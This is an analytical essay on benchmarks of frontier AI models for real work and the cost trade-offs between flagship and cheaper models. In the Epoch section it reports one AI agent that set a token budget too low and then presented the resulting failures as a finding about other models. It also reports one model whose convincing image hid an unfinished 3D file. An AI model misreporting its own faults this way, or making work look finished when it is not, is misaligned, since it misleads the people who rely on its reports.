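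Some of the longer rise came from better test conditions. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds that could control a full desktop computer and run for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until it passed review or the budget ran out. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The step from 4.2% to 15.8% therefore partly reflects these changes, and Anthropic's table doesn't give the budgets used for the November scores.

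The formula for the cost of a correct result gives a rough estimate of what Fable 5.2's lead is worth. Suppose an attempt with Opus 5.5 costs $50 and the client spends $100 checking it. Opus 5.5 succeeds 21.3% of the time, so each acceptable project costs about $706. Fable 5.2 would match that at $191 per attempt, nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5. If checking were free, Fable 5.2 could cost at most $97 per attempt and still match Opus 5.5.

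The Center for AI Safety also found that models' success rates on these projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours a professional had needed increased. This is evidence against the simple step formula, which predicts that models do worse on longer projects because each hour of human work adds steps and chances to fail. Models finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Human hours may therefore be a poor guide to which jobs to give a model, except in fields such as software, where METR found the expected decline.

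The results were hard to check cheaply. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human reviewers about older models' overall success. But it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. At least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were therefore failures. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

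A second model may also share the first one's weaknesses. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when models from two laboratories failed the same office task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so the finding is worth following up but not settled. If it holds more widely, using one laboratory's model to check another's will catch fewer errors than independent checks would.

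### Office work: GDPval and Epoch AI's own tasks

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, tests models on shorter and more clearly defined tasks. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, it covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and expert graders compared the models' work with people's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human performance in nearly all sectors. The win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in a year.

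A month later, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use real work and human judges, so the kind of job must explain much of the difference. GDPval supplied all the context in one request, and Transformer notes that models seemed weaker in occupations that depend on judgement or on working out what a client wants. The Remote Labor Index requires complete projects, often with several files made in specialised software. A company whose work comes as self-contained requests could have benefited from a model that was nearly useless to a freelance animator.

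OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% fewer output tokens. Together with the 20% price cut, this lowers the output charge by 38%. GPT-6.2 Sol improved on its predecessor by 5.3 points. OpenAI measured both gains on its own test, and because they only compare each model with an earlier version, they don't show how often the work would satisfy a client.

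Epoch AI applied a stricter standard to tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research. It scored models on the criteria it would use for an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong found in November that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard either.

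A model that scores 65% can still save time, but less than 65% of it. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours and has 20 criteria. Reviewing the model's attempt takes an hour, and fixing each unmet criterion takes 20 minutes. If the model misses seven criteria, the employee spends three hours and 20 minutes on the task and saves 40 minutes.

| Criteria met | Review and repair | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
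| 40% | 5 hours | −1 hour |
| 65% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100%, trusted without review | None | 4 hours |

Going from 65% to 80% more than doubles the saving, and the largest gain comes when the employee can stop reviewing. Epoch has already passed this point with a simple chart-making task, which it removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work.

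Few complex tasks have reached this stage. In June, Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria on the long office projects in AA-Briefcase, but Artificial Analysis found that it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. When a single missed requirement makes the work unusable, a model's average score can rise for a long time before buyers benefit much.

### Why buyers may see little difference

Flagships can also be hard to tell apart because they perform about equally well on a buyer's tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on business workflows in areas such as human resources and customer service. Fable 5 completed 51%, Google's lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash 50% and GPT-5.5 47%. A firm with similar work would have had little reason to pay extra for Fable 5. On the newer version of AA-Briefcase in Anthropic's launch table, Fable 5.2 meets 66.1% of the criteria and Opus 5.5 meets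 61.2%. But Opus 5.5 leads by 15 points in the benchmark's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. That lead is equivalent to winning about 52% of the time.

Anthropic recommends its cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for most everyday coding and office work and reserves Fable 5.2 for the most ambitious technical tasks. Mowshowitz agrees that Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better for most purposes, but expects a difference on difficult, complex or long tasks. IBTimes UK reports that many OpenAI employees turn first to the cheaper Sol. By OpenAI's figures, Sol scores within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. A laboratory's advice to buy its cheaper product is more believable than a sales claim, though a shortage of computing capacity would also give it a reason to offer that advice.

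One academic study seems to offer stronger evidence that models have become alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate how closely ten AI products' answers to 62 questions matched reference answers written by experts. The researchers converted the ratings into a deviation score, from 0% for a perfect match to 100% for no match. Eight of the ten products, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, scored between 78% and 81%, too close together to separate statistically. The other two, Claude and Gemini, scored 47% and 49%.

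The study is weak evidence for that conclusion. Raters compared each answer with a single reference, so a correct answer that took another approach could score badly. Even in mathematics, ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had a deviation of about 80%, while ratings chosen at random would have averaged 50%. GPT-5.2 is strong at mathematics, so a result worse than chance suggests that the ratings probably didn't measure correctness. Eight products also scored near the bottom of the five-point scale, which may have hidden real differences between them, as happens near the top of a saturated benchmark.

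The study also did not compare flagships with cheaper models or with their predecessors. It used the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the light Gemini 3 Flash, and ran every model on default settings in a web browser. The same people collected the answers and later rated them with the names removed, so some may have recognised answers they had already seen. The researchers list diminishing returns as one of three possible explanations, alongside similar training and a limit of the method, and cannot tell which is right. Taken at face value, the gap of about 30 points between the two groups would suggest that the choice of model matters a lot.

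How buyers use models may be more informative than how they rate answers, but usage figures are easy to misread. Investors and companies that resell access to models have an interest in the numbers they publish, and their customers may not be typical. A model's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as Sol, so if a company used both with the same mix of input and output, Sol could process 80% of the tokens and account for only half of the bill. The token share alone would suggest that the company had little use for Astra, even though it spent as much on Astra as on Sol. Agents make token shares even harder to interpret because they reread long histories at the low rate for cached input.

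Even a company that values a flagship model highly may send it only a small part of its work. Suppose the $3.50 model from the earlier example can do everything the $0.50 model can, plus half of the tasks the cheap one fails. The company tries the cheap model first and sends the 40% of tasks that fail the check to the expensive one. With checks at $2 each, this costs an average of $4.70 per task and completes 80% of them. Using the expensive model for everything would also complete 80%, but at $5.50 per task. Trying the cheap model first saves money only if a check costs less than $4.
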